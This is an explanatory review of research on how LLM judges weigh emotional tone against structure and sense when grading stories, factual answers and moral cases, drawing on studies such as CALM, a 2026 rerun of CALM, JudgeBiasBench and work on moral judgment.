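# Emotion and structure in how language models judge writing

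## What it means for a judge to lean on emotion

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score a text or choose the better of two. Developers use the verdicts to compare models and, increasingly, as a reward signal for training new ones. The texts these judges grade include stories and poems, many of them written by other language models. If the verdicts depend more on how moving a text is than on whether it holds together, the rankings will too, and models trained on the scores may learn the same preference. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but it is hard to state precisely.

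### How the grading works

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, a study of twelve biases in LLM judges, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the two usual forms of judging. In scoring, the judge receives an instruction, a task and one text, and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it receives two texts and returns a preference. They consider scoring less reliable because, without a reference answer, the context can easily sway the number. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of judges on students' mathematics, pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while rubric grading and feedback to students need a score that doesn't depend on comparison with another text.

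One story-writing benchmark has used both scores and pairwise comparisons. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page says that each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and seven LLM graders scored every story on a 16-question rubric, giving a mean between 0 and 10. Later versions compare stories head to head. Those ratings depend on which models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change even when its stories haven't. The choice of form also limits what a test of the judge can detect. Changing one feature of a story can move its score by half a point, but a pairwise verdict can only flip or stay the same, so researchers measure the share of verdicts that stay the same, called the robustness rate.

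Researchers have language models judge stories because the alternatives are inaccurate or too expensive. A program can't check a story as it would a sum, because a single prompt has countless good stories and no correct one. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), who collected story pairs and readers' votes from a Reddit writing forum for *LitBench*, say that expert readers judge reliably but cost far too much at the scale on which models write. Simpler formulas are a poor substitute. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found a correlation of 0.07 between one index designed to measure creativity and readers' creativity ratings. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, wanted people to compare the stories that their methods produced, but concluded that readers disagree so much that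 a reliable answer would need a prohibitively large budget. They had an LLM judge grade the stories on six dimensions instead, including coherence.

### One passage, and the terms it illustrates

An invented passage will serve for all the definitions:

> Nora took her father's coat from the hook. In the pocket she found the list he had written on the morning he died: bread, stamps, a card for Nora. She walked to the shop and bought all three.

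Affect is the emotional content of a text. Here the events convey it, since no word names a feeling. A writer could instead name the feeling ("Heartbroken, she walked to the shop") or convey it through tone. Some graders treat these methods differently. For example, the rubric in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives a low mark to emotion that a story merely asserts.

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or activating it is. *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked readers to rate literary excerpts on both, and its instructions define arousal as independent of valence. Valence ran from 1 for "extremely unpleasant" to 9 for "extremely pleasant", and arousal from "extremely calm" to "extremely activated". If a passage about Nora's quiet grief is changed so that she tears the coat from the hook and screams into the lining, the valence stays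 low while the arousal goes up. Sentiment is coarser because it only classifies a text as positive, neutral or negative. Both versions of the passage would be labeled "negative", so the label wouldn't distinguish quiet grief from screaming.

Su and colleagues also distinguish the emotion a text expresses from the emotion it evokes in a reader. The text about Nora expresses grief, but a reader may feel grief too, or tenderness at the card, or not much at all.

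Structure is how a text is put together, and the word covers at least four things that an editor can change separately:

- Sentence form: the three sentences could become one long one.
- Order of events as told: the passage could open in the shop and go back to the coat.
- Causal plot: without the list, Nora buys a card for no reason.
- Overall form: the same events could make a letter or a poem.

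Opening the story in the shop does not harm the causal plot, since the list is still why Nora buys the things. A judge that ignores this change has not necessarily missed a defect. Deleting the list, however, damages the plot by removing her reason for buying them.

Sense is what the sentences mean and whether they make a coherent whole. If the father wrote the list on the morning *after* he died, every sentence would still be grammatical and the mood would hardly change, but in a realistic story the passage would no longer make sense.

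### Three claims that come apart

A critic who complains that a judge "falls for emotion" may mean any of these:

- The judge's score moves when only the emotion of the text changes.
- The score fails to move when an editor damages the structure or the sense.
- The judge gives reasons that do not match what moved its score.

Testing the claim about emotion requires a controlled edit, which changes one feature of a text and is meant to leave the others alone. For example, someone adds "heartbroken" to Nora's walk, keeps the events the same, and has the judge score both versions. The average change in score over many such pairs is the judge's emotional sensitivity. Ye and colleagues list a related effect, sentiment bias, in which a preference for positive or negative emotional expression affects the verdict.

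Evidence that a judge rewards emotional words doesn't show that it misses structural damage. A judge might add a point for "heartbroken" and still take off three when a list is deleted from the text, so the deletion has to be tested directly. The average change in score under edits of this kind is the judge's structural sensitivity, and edits to meaning need to be measured separately. The nearest counterpart in reasoning tasks is what Ye and colleagues call fallacy oversight, where a judge may overlook logical errors in the steps and consider only whether the final result is correct.

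The claim about reasons is independent of the other two claims. A judge could respond to emotion and plot exactly as readers do and still credit its verdict to "assured pacing" that is the same in both versions of the text, while another could lean heavily on emotion and say so. Testing this claim requires comparing the judge's explanation with the edit that changed the score, because scores alone don't show whether the explanation is accurate.

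### When a preference for emotion is a fault

Emotional sensitivity is not in itself a defect in a judge of fiction, because fiction is partly meant to move readers. Researchers explicitly include emotion in the criteria they give to human and machine graders. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) notes that social scientists often divide the criteria for a story into cognitive and emotional factors. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) lists both coherence, how much the story makes sense, and empathy, how well the reader understood the character's emotions. The survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) defines empathy more strongly, as whether the story arouses the reader's own emotion. A judge with no emotional sensitivity would be useless for a prompt like "Make me cry in two sentences", which appears in the collection by Fein and colleagues.

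Readers may lean heavily on emotion too. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from their collection, they found that many of the losing stories felt dry and "lacked emotional qualities", while only occasional ones were incoherent or had bad grammar. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had kept only stories with at least ten upvotes, which had probably removed badly broken stories before the comparison. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that readers put structure first and to fault a judge for not doing the same.

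To fault a judge for leaning on emotion, one needs either a baseline showing how much the same edits change human readers' scores or a task on which emotion has no bearing. Ye and colleagues took the second approach and tested sentiment on factual and mathematical questions, where the style of an answer should not affect its quality. Moral cases are less clear, because remorse might reasonably affect what someone thinks of the person who acted. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to the description of an act without changing the act, and collected human ratings of the same edited cases for comparison.

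A reader baseline needs more than a handful of readers. In the study by Su and colleagues, 81 adults rated 39 excerpts segment by segment. A typical reader's ratings across an excerpt correlated with the average of the other readers' ratings at 0.516 for valence and 0.274 for arousal. Because agreement is that low, a judge's disagreement with one reader is weak evidence that it differs from readers in general.

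### What researchers borrow from psychology

The affect heuristic is the idea that people judge many things by a quick impression of good or bad instead of weighing the considerations. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" to mean this felt or perceived goodness or badness. They suggest that images in the mind carry positive and negative tags, and that people consult this "affect pool" because it is easier than analysis. Their most telling evidence is about risk. In one experiment, researchers told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who learned that the benefits were high also judged the risks to be lower, although they had been told nothing about the risks. Under time pressure, when people had less room for analysis, the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit became much stronger.

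One can test a judge for this by adding grief to Nora's story without changing the plot, then checking whether the score for *coherence* rises along with the score for empathy. Slovic and colleagues also quote the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who thought that people buy the cars they like and then justify the choice. Similarly, a judge may give an explanation that does not match its score.

In the more specific affect-as-information account, people ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and treat the answer as evidence (Schwarz, 2010, *Feelings-as-Information Theory*). In a 1983 study, Schwarz and Gerald Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny and rainy days. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather. Once people had another explanation for their low mood, they stopped treating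 it as evidence about their lives.

Schwarz distinguishes feelings caused by the thing being judged, which are valid information about one's response to it, from feelings with an unrelated source, which can mislead. On his account, a reader who rates Nora's story higher because the list moved her is not making a mistake. Unpleasant feelings also don't have to lower a verdict. He gives the example of someone who feels happy while reading a sad story and concludes that it cannot be a "good sad story". A judge of fiction might therefore reward both grief and joy, and a test that measured only a preference for cheerful text would miss this.

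Schwarz studied how people's own feelings affect their judgments, but when Saim and Jiang apply the theory to language models, the feeling belongs to the narrator of the text, and the model only reads about it. They suggest that models may have absorbed statistical associations between emotional cues and moral verdicts from human-written text. A model that judges fiction could likewise have learned that praise tends to accompany moving stories. Such learning alone would be expected to produce scores that follow the human pattern, so the pattern does not show that a model feels anything.

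### A two-by-two test

Suppose Nora's passage belongs to a longer story, and an editor prepares four versions of it. Two keep the causal plot intact, and the other two leave out the list, so nothing explains what Nora buys. Within each pair, one version is rich in feeling and the other tells the same events plainly. A judge and a group of readers score all four out of 10. The scores are invented.

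| Version | Judge | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact and emotional | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Intact and plain | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Broken and emotional | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Broken and plain | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The emotion effect is the gain from the emotional telling, averaged over both states of the plot. The structure effect is the gain from an intact plot, averaged over both tellings.

- Judge, emotion: ((8.0 − 6.5) + (7.5 − 6.0)) / 2 = 1.5
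- Judge, structure: ((8.0 − 7.5) + (6.5 − 6.0)) / 2 = 0.5
- Readers, emotion: ((8.0 − 7.5) + (6.0 − 5.5)) / 2 = 0.5
- Readers, structure: ((8.0 − 6.0) + (7.5 − 5.5)) / 2 = 2.0

In the judge's scores, emotion counts for three times as much as structure. That ratio alone is weak evidence that the judge leans on emotion, because it depends on how much the editor changed each one. Almost any judge would produce such a ratio if the editor greatly heightened the emotion but only slightly damaged the plot. But readers judged the same four versions, and for them structure counted for four times as much as emotion. Compared with these readers, the judge gives emotion three times as much weight and structure a quarter as much. This difference would support the charge that the judge leans on emotion.

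Leaning on emotion does practical harm in the middle of the ranking. The judge and the readers agree on the best and worst of the four versions, but they disagree on the plain story with an intact structure and the emotional story with a broken one. The judge puts the broken story ahead by 1.0, while the readers put the intact one ahead by 1.5. This is the only disagreement among the six possible pairs, so the judge would match the readers on five of the six, or 83%.

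Real agreement figures fall on either side of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, agreed with readers' votes on 73% of pairs, the best result among the judges that Fein and colleagues used without further training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9% agreement between its judge and human labels for qualities such as genre and tone, compared with 91.6% between the human annotators. These figures are useful, but a judge can reach a respectable level of agreement while weighting emotion and structure quite differently from readers.

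An average can also hide differences between stories. In the invented scores, emotional telling adds 1.5 points whether or not the plot works. If it added 0.5 to the intact story and 2.5 to the broken one, the average would still be 1.5, but the judge would be letting emotion make up for a broken plot, which is a more serious failing. A test can also miss a preference for emotion when scores are already at the maximum. The judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave each of 100 AI-written stories the full 5 points on six criteria, including creativity. Adding emotion to those stories could not have raised their scores, even if the judge favored it.

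The table also doesn't show the judge's reasons. If the judge had explained its 7.5 for the broken and emotional version by praising a tightly constructed plot, that praise could hardly account for the score. The editor had removed the one thing that held the plot together, and restoring it would have raised the score by only half a point.

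## Changing the tone of an answer while its facts stay the same

Ye and colleagues tested sentiment bias on factual questions with CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), their framework for studying twelve biases. Their judges reacted strongly to tone and marked emotional answers down, as judges from 2026 also do.

### How CALM tests for tone

The test uses 500 questions: 150 each from the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, and 200 from ScienceQA, a set of school questions. For each question, the language model GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers, one better and one worse. Under the instruction reprinted in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), the worse answer had to be as factual, as complete and about as long as the better one, but less clear, less coherent and less satisfying to the user. One question asks for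 the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. Both answers reach the same result, but the worse one puts it as "the pen's a dollar, dude", while the better one sets out the steps in plain sentences.

GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one answer in the pair in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep its content, length and conclusion. An angry rewrite of another arithmetic answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and still reaches the right total.

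The judge compares each pair three times. It first sees the two original answers and gives a verdict, y. Then it sees the same originals again and gives a second verdict, y′. Separately, it sees the pair with the emotional rewrite and gives a third, ŷ. Over N pairs, two rates follow:

- Robustness rate: RR = (1/N) Σ I(yᵢ = ŷᵢ)
- Consistency rate: CR = (1/N) Σ I(yᵢ = yᵢ′)

I is 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 when they don't, so each rate is the share of matching verdicts. The consistency rate matters because a language model may give different verdicts on the same prompt, and Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives the share of verdicts that changed because of the rewrite, leaving out those that would have changed anyway. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the consistency rate was 0.999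 and the robustness rate was 0.660, so that share was about 34 verdicts in 100.

### Tone against padding and broken reasoning

The six judges date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. Their robustness to emotional rewriting ranged from 0.651 for Qwen2-72B to 0.804 for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), with GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GLM-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in between. When asked again with nothing changed, the judges gave the same verdict 97.0 to 99.9% of the time, so very little of the change after rewriting was noise. More capable models were no steadier, and ChatGPT was the least affected of the six.

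Two other tests used the same questions. In the verbosity test, GPT-4-Turbo padded the worse answer with redundant sentences, and robustness stayed between 0.884 and 0.977, so padding changed far fewer verdicts than tone did. In the fallacy-oversight test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer so that its reasoning was nonsense but its final result was still right. Judges should then change their verdict, because the other answer is now better, and they did so in 91.7 to 98.5% of cases.

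These judges evidently paid some attention to whether the text made sense, but the damage to it was extreme. In the broken version of the pen problem, the magazine's price depends on unicorn horns and the pen's on the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that catches this could still miss one false step in an otherwise sensible answer.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the effect of tone with a case in which the judge also missed a factual mistake. The question was whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred a formal answer to a chatty one, then switched to the chatty one when the formal answer was made angry. It still found the angry version "more direct and technically precise", but thought the confrontational tone might put some users off. It called the answers accurate both times, although both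 versions of the formal answer wrongly place "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". This is only one case, but it is the pattern that critics of emotional judging worry about, with the emotion counting against the answer.

### Emotion counts against the better answer

A robustness rate measures how often verdicts changed, but not which answer gained. Ye and colleagues also report the rates separately for each tone and for whether the better or worse answer carried it. The judges changed 1 to 13% of their verdicts when the worse answer became emotional. When the better answer became sad, angry or fearful, five of the six judges changed 62 to 76% of their verdicts, and the sixth, ChatGPT, changed 34 to 36%.

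The judges tended to prefer the unemotional answer. They chose the better answer less often when it was rewritten in an emotional tone, and tended to choose it more often when the worse answer was rewritten that way.

The headline figures understate the effect because they average all eight conditions, four tones on each of two answers. In half of these conditions, the emotional tone was added to the answer the judge had already rejected, so a bias against emotion would not change the verdict. GPT-4-Turbo's robustness of 0.653 is the average of about 0.39 when the better answer was emotional and about 0.91 when the worse one was.

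These percentages are high, but both answers in each pair are correct, so the judges chose a less clear answer rather than a false one.

When the better answer had a cheerful tone, the median judge of the six kept 73% of its verdicts, compared with 32% for anger, 31% for sadness and 27% for fear. Valence therefore seems to matter more than arousal, because sadness is usually a calmer state than anger or fear but reduced the share of verdicts kept by about as much. This is tentative because nobody measured how intense the rewrites were.

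### The same test on judges of 2026

To see whether the effect had faded as models improved, Lukassen and colleagues ran CALM's material in October 2026 on two of the original judges that were still available, five LLM judges from 2026 and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text, so it is much cheaper to use as a judge.

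Lukassen and colleagues' rerun uses only 150 of the 500 questions that Ye and colleagues list, because CALM's released file contains emotional rewrites for only those 150. The file also always puts the better answer first, which would make a judge that favors whichever answer comes first look accurate, so Lukassen and colleagues put the better answer first in only half of the pairs.

The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had robustness rates of 0.81 and 0.69, almost the same as the 0.804 and 0.699 in the original study. The 2026 judges were no more robust, with rates of 0.60 to 0.71. The rewrites changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts by the 2026 judges beyond what chance would explain, compared with 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30 for GPT-4o. Two of the 2026 judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoned briefly before answering, with no visible benefit.

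Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when the whole 95% interval for the share of verdicts it changes beyond chance lies above 5 in 100. By that rule, emotional tone biased all fifteen judges. Such effects can shrink. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the old judges, but at most 6 in 100 for the 2026 judges.

The effect is in the same direction as in CALM, and it is clearer. The table shows the share of verdicts that favored the better answer, averaged over the four tones.

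| LLM judge | Original pair | Better answer emotional | Worse answer emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only judge in the table whose accuracy also dropped a little when the worse answer was emotional, so the emotion sometimes led it to choose that answer.

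The order of the tones has shifted slightly. The next table shows how many of the median judge's verdicts in each group stayed the same after each tone was added to the better answer.

| Tone | CALM's six judges | LLM judges of 2026 | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sad | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Angry | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Fearful | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

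Anger has replaced fear as the tone that hurts an answer most with LLM judges, and cheerfulness hurts more than it used to. Fear is still the worst tone for typed decision models.

The 2026 LLM judges reacted correctly to nonsensical reasoning in 89 to 97% of cases. An angry tone on the better answer changed about 80% of the median judge's verdicts. Making a sound answer angry was thus nearly as costly to it as making its reasoning absurd. The comparison is rough, because the two edits are not matched for size and the questions only partly overlap. It still suggests that tone carries great weight even for judges that notice broken logic. (GPT-3.5 Turbo noticed it in only 62% of cases in the rerun, far below the 91.7% in the original study.)

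Typed decision models return probabilities, so their output shows how far a judgment moved as well as whether the verdict changed. This comes close to measuring emotional sensitivity directly. For the median model, giving the better answer a fearful tone lowered its probability of winning by 0.58, a sad tone by 0.56, an angry tone by 0.47 and a cheerful one by 0.29. Adding a tone to the better answer reversed about half of the verdicts that the models had given with more than 90% confidence, whereas in most of the other tests they changed mainly the verdicts they had been unsure of.

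### Whether a frightened answer is a worse answer

One could defend the judges for considering tone, since their instructions are to choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, with helpfulness listed first among the things to consider. They are told to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, but not tone. A pupil who asks for help with arithmetic and gets "Do I have to spell it out for you?" has a fair complaint about the answer. A solution written in a frightened tone might also make the pupil doubt a correct result.

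CALM's design makes this defense hard to dismiss, because the two answers in each pair are equally correct. The judge's ranking therefore already rests on presentation, even though presentation is not supposed to matter on factual questions. If a judge may prefer plain steps to "the pen's a dollar, dude", it is hard to see why it should not be allowed to prefer the chatty answer to an insulting one. The defense is strongest for angry answers and weaker for sad ones, which insult nobody but still lost most of their comparisons.

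A second difficulty is that the rewrites may have changed more than tone. The angry rewrites are also slangy and clipped. The better answer's advantage came partly from its formal, orderly style, which a rewrite can remove along with its calm tone.

Ye and colleagues had five students with expertise in language processing and bias detection check the rewrites, deciding each case by majority vote. The students found the intended emotion in at least 98.4% of the rewrites and no other bias in 93.0 to 97.4%, depending on the tone and the answer. Other biases in at most 7% of rewrites can't account for judges changing two thirds of their verdicts. But the students were checking for unintended biases and whether the information was preserved, and a rewrite can keep the information and add no other bias while becoming harder to follow. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that only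 rewrites that keep clarity the same could show how much of the effect is due to tone.

Neither study includes a neutral rewrite by the same model, which would have shown how much rewriting alone changes verdicts. The cheerful version is a partial substitute, because the same model wrote it under the same instructions. The median CALM judge kept 73% of its verdicts after a cheerful rewrite, against roughly 30% after the other tones. Rewriting alone can therefore explain at most the smaller part of the effect. The difference between cheerful and unpleasant versions must come from the emotion, or from something else that GPT-4-Turbo changes only when it writes unpleasant emotions.

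Lukassen and colleagues also asked the typed decision models about each of the six criteria in the instruction separately. Averaged over both answers and all tones, adding emotion to an answer lowered its probability by 0.26 for helpfulness, which is defensible, but also by 0.25 for accuracy, although the facts had not changed. The smallest drop, 0.14, was for creativity. This pattern resembles the affect heuristic. However, the models had to pick one answer as more accurate even though both were right, so they may have fallen back on their overall preference. The result would be more troubling if the models could have declared a tie and still marked the emotional answer down.

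Different judges also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. For the LLM judges, the prompt accounts for 90% of the variation in whether a verdict changed under an emotional tone. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that either those prompts are hard for any model or the rewrites changed more than the tone. Part of the 90% probably comes from the study's design, since half of the prompts gave the emotional tone to the worse answer, and verdicts almost never changed on those.

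Two more kinds of evidence would help. The first is a comparison with human readers, which neither study has. People who vote on chatbot answers tend to favor a positive tone, so they might well penalize cheerfulness less than these judges do, but it is unclear how they would rate a proof written in a frightened tone. The second is pairs in which one answer is false. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) looked for unknown biases in judges and tested them on questions with an objectively correct answer, where preferring the other answer is a mistake regardless of style. They also checked that their effects did not come from longer responses or altered answers. Varying the emotional tone in such a test would show whether a judge chooses a false answer over a true one that has an unpleasant tone.

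### Testing for a liking instead of a dislike

JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced in March 2026, comes closer to this and looks for the opposite preference. It starts from pairs of responses to users' requests, with human labels for which response is better. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash removed or weakened the emotion in the better response and added emotion to the worse one. A judge that likes emotion will be drawn to the wrong response. The measure is the share of correct verdicts that the edit turned into wrong ones:

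- Bias sensitivity rate = (verdicts right before the edit and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the edit)

Starting from correct verdicts has an advantage over CALM's robustness rate, because a judge that simply misunderstood the original pair doesn't count as biased. The results for sentiment depend heavily on the kind of judge:

- General-purpose models released in 2025 mostly had low rates: 3.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, 5.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.3% for o4-mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older, had 22.3%.
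- Seven reward models, which score one response at a time and supply the training signal for other models, ranged from 4.7 to 14.9%.
- Four models that developers had fine-tuned specifically for judging ranged from 20.6 to 51.4%. The highest was Prometheus-7B-V2.0.

The strong judges' low rates fit the finding from CALM. A judge that dislikes emotion passes this test easily, because the emotion is always in the response it should reject anyway. The test therefore shows that emotion seldom attracts these judges, but not that they ignore it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's higher rate also agrees with the rerun of CALM, where it was the only LLM judge that an emotional tone drew towards the worse answer.

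The fine-tuned judges look like real exceptions, but their rates of changed verdicts include some that would have changed if the same comparison were simply repeated. JudgeLM-7B, with a rate of 23.9%, picked the better response in only 49.6% of the original sentiment pairs, which is no better than guessing, so chance may explain many of its reversals. Chance is a less likely explanation for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, which picked the better response in 65.2% of the pairs and then reversed half of those verdicts.

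Zhou and colleagues excluded pairs in which the worse response was more than twice as long as the better one. After editing, they kept only the pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human label, which left 397 of 500 for sentiment. This filter removes rewrites that reversed which response was better. It may also remove pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged because of their emotion, which would make similar judges look more robust than they are. Two doctoral students checked a sample that included only twelve sentiment pairs, and found the emotion present and the order of quality unchanged in all twelve.

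### Training judges to ignore the cue

As a simple remedy, Ye and colleagues suggest having a model check the material for biases before anyone relies on a verdict. In their trial, GPT-4-Turbo correctly identified sentiment bias in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 72%. But a model that recognizes a tone may still be influenced by it. In the dictionary case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the confrontational tone and changed its verdict because of it.

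Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples of bias. For stylistic biases such as sentiment, they had GPT-4o write extra responses that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed the misleading feature, then trained the judges to prefer the good response. They trained judges that write out a verdict first on a small set of worked explanations, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Reward models learned to score the good response above both the ordinary bad response and the biased ones.

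After training with bias examples, the share of correct verdicts that the edits overturned, across all twelve biases, fell from 26.9% to 10.8% for a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B. The same training without those examples reduced it only to 20.7%, so the examples account for much of the improvement. Compared with ordinary preference training, the share fell from 33.3% to 12.2% for a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 31.2% to 9.3% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on general tests of judging changed little.

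These totals do not show whether the judges became less sensitive to emotion. Only 397 of the 4,504 test pairs concern sentiment, and the Qwen judge's rate for sentiment was 12.3% before training, less than half its overall rate. Most of the improvement must have been on other biases.

Before training, the edits lowered the Qwen judge's accuracy from 71.8% to 61.4%. After training, the judge did better on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the original ones (72.1%). Both reward models show the same reversal. A judge that had learned to ignore the added features should do about equally well on both sets, so the reversal suggests that the judge had learned to treat the features as signs of a bad response. The training data could have taught it this, since stylistic features such as emotion were added only to bad responses. Some of the reversal could have another cause, such as the edits making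 the better response easier to recognize.

If the judges did learn this for emotion, the training would have strengthened the bias against emotional answers that CALM found, and the change would count as an improvement on JudgeBiasBench's sentiment test. Lukassen and colleagues recommend adding each cue to the answer where it can do harm, or to both answers. For a judge trained this way, the case to check is a correct answer in a frightened voice paired with a wrong answer in a calm one.

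## Adding a feeling to a moral case while the act stays the same

A judge may have good reason to consider emotion in a moral case, unlike in a factual question. Saim and Jiang added a single feeling to each of several thousand short moral cases. Pleasant feelings mostly raised language models' ratings of how acceptable the act was, and unpleasant ones mostly lowered them. The ratings moved by more than a point in the most sensitive model and by very little in others.

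### How the feeling gets into the case

Saim and Jiang took most of their cases from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday moral situations. They used situations from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 4,678 with the least agreement about the moral rule at stake. They also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves from the ETHICS benchmark.

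For each case, GPT-5.1 chose one positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and one negative emotion (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It then added each emotion to the case using whichever of four templates sounded most natural: "Feeling [emotion]", "Out of [emotion]", "In my [emotion]", or an adverb such as "angrily". It was instructed not to explain why the narrator felt that way.

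One neutral case is "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter". The positive version adds "Feeling joy, I am" before those words, and the negative version adds "Feeling remorse, I am". Seven models rated all three versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

However, the act does not always stay quite the same. "Out of compassion" makes the feeling a motive, and a motive can affect whether an act was right. The rating prompt may also have enlarged the effect. The models saw the three versions together and were instructed to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which suggests that it does change. A model that saw only one version might have reacted less.

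### How far the ratings moved

The table gives the average change from the neutral version on the contested everyday cases. The last column is the standard deviation across cases of the changes under negative emotion.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Spread, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 1.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 2.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 1.35 |
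| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.79 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 1.10 |

With Qwen-3-8B, the positive and negative versions of the same act were about 2.4 points apart on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.36 with GPT-5.1 and 0.05 with Gemini-3-Flash.

Adding emotion can change a model's individual ratings a lot while barely changing the average. With negative emotion, Qwen-3-30B's ratings rose by only 0.15 on average, but the changes varied more than those of Qwen-3-8B, so large rises and large falls were cancelling out. Much of the cancelling came from remorse, which tends to raise ratings. Without the remorse cases, Qwen-3-30B's average change was −0.38.

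The shifts were about as large when Saim and Jiang repeated the test on situations with broad agreement about the norm, where the right verdict is less in doubt. Llama-3.1-8B moved more than before (+1.18 and −0.87), while Qwen-3-8B moved less (+0.97 and −0.64).

Like the CALM tests, the study has no neutral rewrite, but added words alone can't explain why positive and negative emotions moved the ratings in opposite directions. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, did include a neutral condition, and it made a large difference. They put a short, morally irrelevant passage before each case, such as a pleasant one about a picnic, a neutral one about getting ready for work, or an unpleasant one about a foul smell.

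When one option was clearly right, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose it by an average of 30 percentage points compared with no passage. Compared with neutral passages, the drop was at most 9 points for any model, so most of Llama's drop came from having any passage at all. Emotion mattered more when models judged other people's behavior. Unpleasant passages raised the probability that Gemma-3-4B would call an act wrong by 48 points compared with no passage and by 53 compared with a neutral one.

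### When an unreasonable claim overtakes a reasonable one

The ETHICS claims come in groups of four that differ by a few words. In one group, the narrator claims to be justified in expecting a boyfriend to pay for... dinner

 on an anniversary or a birthday, which impartial observers consider reasonable, or else because his brother has died or because the narrator cheated on him, which they don't. All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions. Saim and Jiang then compared the ratings within each group:

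- Gap: G = average rating of the two reasonable claims − average rating of the two unreasonable ones
- Contrast collapse: the gap is smaller with the emotion than without it, |G with emotion| < |G without|
- Contrast flip: G changes sign, so the order of the two kinds of claim reverses

In the worked example, the reasonable claims average 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0 before a negative emotion is added, a gap of 2.5. Afterward, the averages are 4.0 and 4.5, a gap of −0.5. The gap has shrunk and changed sign, so the group counts as both a collapse and a flip.

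Llama-3.1-8B had the highest flip rate, 20% of groups under negative emotion. Qwen-3-8B's rate was 18% under positive emotion and 19% under negative emotion, and GPT-OSS-20B's was 14% and 16%, respectively. Llama-3.3-70B's rate was 7% under both, and the other three models had rates of 3% or 4%.

Collapse was much more common, occurring in 18 to 52% of groups under positive emotion and 30 to 58% under negative emotion. These figures are weak evidence that emotion blurred the distinction, because even a slight narrowing of the gap counts as collapse. Small random changes would narrow the gap about half the time, so a rate near 50% could be due to chance. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest collapse rate, 58%, but a flip rate of only 4%.

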